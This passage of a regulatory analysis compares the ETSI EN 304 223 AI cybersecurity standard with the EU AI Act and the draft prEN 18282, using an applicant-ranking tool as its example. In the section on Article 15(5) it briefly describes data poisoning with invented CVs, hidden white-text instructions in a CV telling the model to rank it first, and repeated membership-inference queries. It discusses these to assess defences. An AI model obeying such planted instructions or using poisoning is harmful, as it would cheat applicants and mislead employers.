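The clearest sign of uptake by a public body outside the UK is guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre on secure AI adoption for public sector organisations (NCSC-IE, 2026). It includes an appendix on "ETSI guidelines and mapping to CyFun", a general cybersecurity framework from Belgium. One of its two scenarios is close to the hospital's case: a government department builds a public chatbot for a citizen information service. The guidance is only advice and does not make a public body or its suppliers conform. The same is true of the joint guidance on AI agents, which also cites EN 304 223.

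Certification was still a future prospect when ETSI wrote its guide. ETSI hoped the guide would support specifications that "could inform future assurance and certification programmes". Neither its press release of January 2026 nor its magazine article of May mentions a certification scheme or a procurement rule based on the standard. A buyer can still write the standard into a contract, but would be wise to name the records it expects, such as the test report and the threat model, rather than just ask for "conformity".

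The UK government had not made the promised update to its code in January 2026, when Wired-Gov carried an announcement that it would happen "soon". The delay matters little to anyone applying the code, because the code and the ETSI standard are so similar.

ETSI has tried to make the standard easier to adopt outside Europe. It reports that it has mapped the requirements to NIST's AI cybersecurity profile and to Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems. Such a mapping pairs each requirement with its nearest equivalent in the other document, so a company that already follows Singapore's guidelines could reuse its evidence and look only for the gaps. The mapping does not make the documents interchangeable, and ETSI does not report that either NIST or Singapore accepts conformity with EN 304 223 in place of its own framework.

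ETSI's publications contain no evidence that the standard improves security. Mueck (2026), in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, argues that compliance gives users a "clear advantage" because they can be sure that a product's makers have considered key design principles, and do not have to trust a vaguely documented proprietary solution. Mueck chairs ETSI's board, and the article contains no data on breaches, successful attacks or even users' trust. The argument also holds only if someone has checked the claim of compliance. ETSI also uses its magazine to promise businesses lower compliance costs, again without figures. To measure the effect on security, researchers would have to compare conforming organisations with similar non-conforming ones, but they could not reliably tell the two groups apart without an agreed method of assessment.

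## Does following the standard satisfy the EU AI Act?

Following EN 304 223 does not by itself satisfy the EU AI Act. An organisation can use its work under the standard as evidence that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but the standard does not give a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal gives that presumption. CEN and CENELEC are writing a harmonised standard for cybersecurity, prEN 18282, which was still a draft in October 2026.

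### How a standard gains legal effect

The route from a requirement in the AI Act to a presumption of conformity has five steps:

1. The Act sets the requirement. Under Article 15(5), high-risk AI systems must be able to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.
2. The Commission requests standards. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, one of which is cybersecurity.
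3. CEN and CENELEC write, consult on and publish the standard. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not write the text.
4. The Commission reviews the published standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the legal requirements accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.
5. Article 40 then gives the presumption to any high-risk system that conforms to the standard, for the requirements the standard covers.

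The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. If the software conforms to a cited cybersecurity standard, an authority that thinks it insecure has to show that it does not comply with the Act. Without such a standard, the company has to show that it does.

The second and third steps have taken much longer than planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. By the time of the update, only EN 18286, on quality management, had completed all five steps. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*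 (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption

ETSI's members proposed EN 304 223 themselves, not in response to a request from the Commission. ETSI is one of three bodies that can receive such requests, but the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to the other two, CEN and CENELEC. The national vote made EN 304 223 a European Norm but gave it no role under the Act.

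The Commission had not cited EN 304 223 as a harmonised standard for the Act by 21 October 2026, when EN 18286 was the only one. A citation since then would be very surprising, because the Commission never requested EN 304 223 and is waiting for another standard on the same subject. EN 304 223 also lacks the annex that maps the legal requirements to a standard's clauses, which harmonised standards cited for the Act include. EVS (2025) lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223 in its Estonian catalogue.

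The company with the applicant-ranking software can still use EN 304 223 to help show that its system meets Article 15. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in other ways. The Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Under Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions in this documentation and list any other relevant standards it has used. The company can list EN 304 223 there and include the threat model and test reports it produced by following the standard. An authority may find this evidence persuasive but is free to reject it.

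So the company could truthfully write that it follows EN 304 223 and that the attached records show how the software resists attack, but not that following the standard makes the software "AI Act compliant". Its competitors are in the same position for now, because none of them can have a presumption of conformity on cybersecurity until the Commission cites a standard for it.

For some manufacturers, the difference affects whether they need an outside assessment, as well as the burden of proof. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, for all the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. Conforming to EN 304 223 does not count towards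 this.

### The draft written for Article 15(5)

CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) has the stated aim of supporting Article 15(5), and its scope clause closely follows that paragraph's wording. It is narrower than EN 304 223 in one respect and much more detailed in others.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | European Norm since December 2025 | Draft |
| Systems | Any AI system meant for deployment | High-risk systems, though others can use it |
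| Conventional cybersecurity | Included | Out of scope |
| Arrangement | By lifecycle phase | By type of attack |
| Indirect prompt injection | Only in the introduction | Defined, with a clause on threats to generative AI |
| Testing | Required, with no test methods | Separate clauses for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team testing |
| Link to the AI Act | No mapping annex | Annex ZA |
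| Price | Free | From €149.80 for the German edition of the draft |

The main part of the draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. For data poisoning, for example, the company might vet its sources of old CVs (prevent), look for suspicious clusters of records (detect), withdraw an affected model (respond), retrain it on clean data (resolve) and limit what the software can decide without a person (control). An organisation that follows EN 304 223 might do all of this, but it would have to assemble the sequence itself from provisions under several principles.

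The draft prEN 18282 is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, which EN 304 223 lacks. These criteria may be modest, since the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page and probably leaves the provider to set the pass marks. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can also use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether a system meets prEN 18282 as well, but they would at least be using the same list of attacks and tests.

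The draft prEN 18282 does not make EN 304 223 a condition of conformity. It has no normative references, and its annex on related standards is informative. A company could still use both standards, because prEN 18282 leaves the security of ordinary servers, software and networks to other standards. A company that has already addressed access control and its supply chain under EN 304 223 could keep that work and add the attack-specific measures and tests from prEN 18282.

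It is unclear when providers will be able to rely on prEN 18282. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. In September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed it as under development. The European Parliament's October update gave the same status to all the standards except EN 18286. The iTeh catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the draft "Not Harmonized".

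That date may depend on skipping the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 that, as an exceptional measure, they could publish delayed AI standards without one if the public enquiry had a positive outcome. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first edition could contain faults that commenters had already pointed out. ETSI's procedure for EN 304 223 was stricter on this point, since any technical comment would have sent the text back to the committee.

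CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in late October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard just under a year later. At the same speed, the Commission would cite prEN 18282 in about May 2027. This estimate is rough because it rests on one case, and a technical standard on cybersecurity could well take longer to review than one on quality management.

### ETSI's case

ETSI presents the standard as closely connected to the Act. In its May 2026 magazine article, it gives alignment with European legislation, "including the EU AI Act", as one reason EN status matters, and describes the standard as "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cybersecurity provisions. It also lists experts from JTC 21 among the contributors and refers readers to TR 104 065, a technical report that maps the requirements to the Act.

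These points are reasonable, but none of them creates a presumption of conformity. Consulting JTC 21 makes conflicts between the two committees' standards less likely, but it does not give a document legal effect. Even JTC 21's own guide to its standards, CEN and CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, "will not lead to presumption of conformity". TR 104 065 can help a company find the provisions relevant to an article of the Act. But it is ETSI's own view of the match, whereas the Commission reviews a harmonised standard against the Act before citing it.

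ETSI slightly overstates the standard's usefulness when it adds that it is particularly useful for high-risk systems "where transparency, risk management, and human oversight are critical". EN 304 223 covers these subjects only as they relate to security, and JTC 21 is writing separate standards on all three.

The roles are another part of ETSI's case. A Developer corresponds roughly to a provider under the Act, and a System Operator to a deployer, but the definitions depend on different facts. A provider is whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. If a recruitment agency pays a software firm to build an applicant-ranking tool, then sells the tool under its own brand, the agency is the provider, even though the software firm did the work of a Developer. A contractor that maintains the tool for a client is a System Operator, but might not be a deployer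 because it does not use the tool under its own authority. The Act has no equivalent of the Data Custodian.

This matters for Article 15 because the provider must build a secure high-risk system. The agency would have to obtain the software firm's threat model and test reports, and could not assume that the firm's conformity with EN 304 223 met the agency's own legal obligations.

### How much of Article 15(5) does it cover?

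Article 15(5) lists several types of attack that a provider's technical measures must address where appropriate. The applicant-ranking software illustrates how fully EN 304 223 covers three of them.

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker might add invented CVs and hiring decisions to the training data so that the software favours graduates of a fake college. The company's record of its public data sources (5.2.4-2) would help it trace the entries once it suspected them. But the standard only recommends covering poisoning in the threat analysis, and the company could conform without searching for planted patterns before release. It would have a better case under Article 15(5) if it treated the recommendation as compulsory and tested for poisoning.

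The standard is stronger on malicious inputs. For example, an applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first. Under 5.1.2-2, the company must design the software to withstand adversarial attacks, which is close to what Article 15(5) requires. But the standard sets no pass mark, so if a test report shows that one hidden instruction in fifty still works, an authority could use it to prove a breach as easily as the company could use it to disprove one.

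The standard only partly covers confidentiality attacks. A rejected applicant's former employer might query the software repeatedly to learn whether the applicant's CV was in the training data. Limiting the rate of requests, which is one way to meet 5.2.2-2, would slow the attack down. But the attack might go unnoticed, because the standard doesn't require the company's customers, as System Operators, to analyse their logs. Article 15(5) of the Act lists detection among the measures that a provider must take where appropriate.

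A more basic mismatch is that EN 304 223 lets the System Operator decide which risks are acceptable, based on its own risk tolerance. The AI Act exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it requires cybersecurity measures appropriate to the risks. A company that ignored an easy attack on its shortlists of applicants because its own losses would be small could probably still conform to the standard, but it would have a poor defence under Article 15. Anyone using the standard as evidence of compliance with the Act should therefore include harm to applicants, patients or other affected people in the risk assessment, and record why any remaining risk is acceptable for them.

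### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 in January 2027 as planned, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months to apply it, and part of that time will pass before the Commission can cite it.

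A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The rule could discourage a company from redesigning an insecure product, because a significant design change would make all the duties apply at once. A routine security patch presumably would not have that effect.

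The regulation left Article 15 unchanged, but it amended Article 40 to require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. This request will go to "the European standardisation organisations", which could include ETSI. But the new standards should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, so it is not obvious that the change gives EN 304 223 a role under the Act.

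The Act's requirements, including Article 15, may not fully apply to some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit them because another product law already gives equal or better protection. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, machine makers can rely on those cited under the AI Act.

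### The Cyber Resilience Act

A high-risk AI system can also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", including hardware and software. If the system falls under that law and meets its essential requirements, the AI Act treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union copied this rule into Article 42 of the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, which are also part of Article 15.

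EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act either, since the Estonian catalogue doesn't link it to any EU law. Manufacturers will need standards written for that act, and these are only starting to appear. The first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### General-purpose models

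Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties begin.

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose AI models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It directs providers to its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Providers can rely on the code to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the code does not give a presumption of conformity. Providers could also use EN 304 223 as evidence, for example of how they protect their model weights, but they would need to describe the actual safeguards because the standard does not name any.

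A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model must meet Article 15 for the whole system, even if the model provider is compliant. To do so, it will often need information that only the model provider has. EN 304 223 requires due diligence on suppliers (5.1.2-7) but cannot oblige them to provide that information. The AI Act requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.
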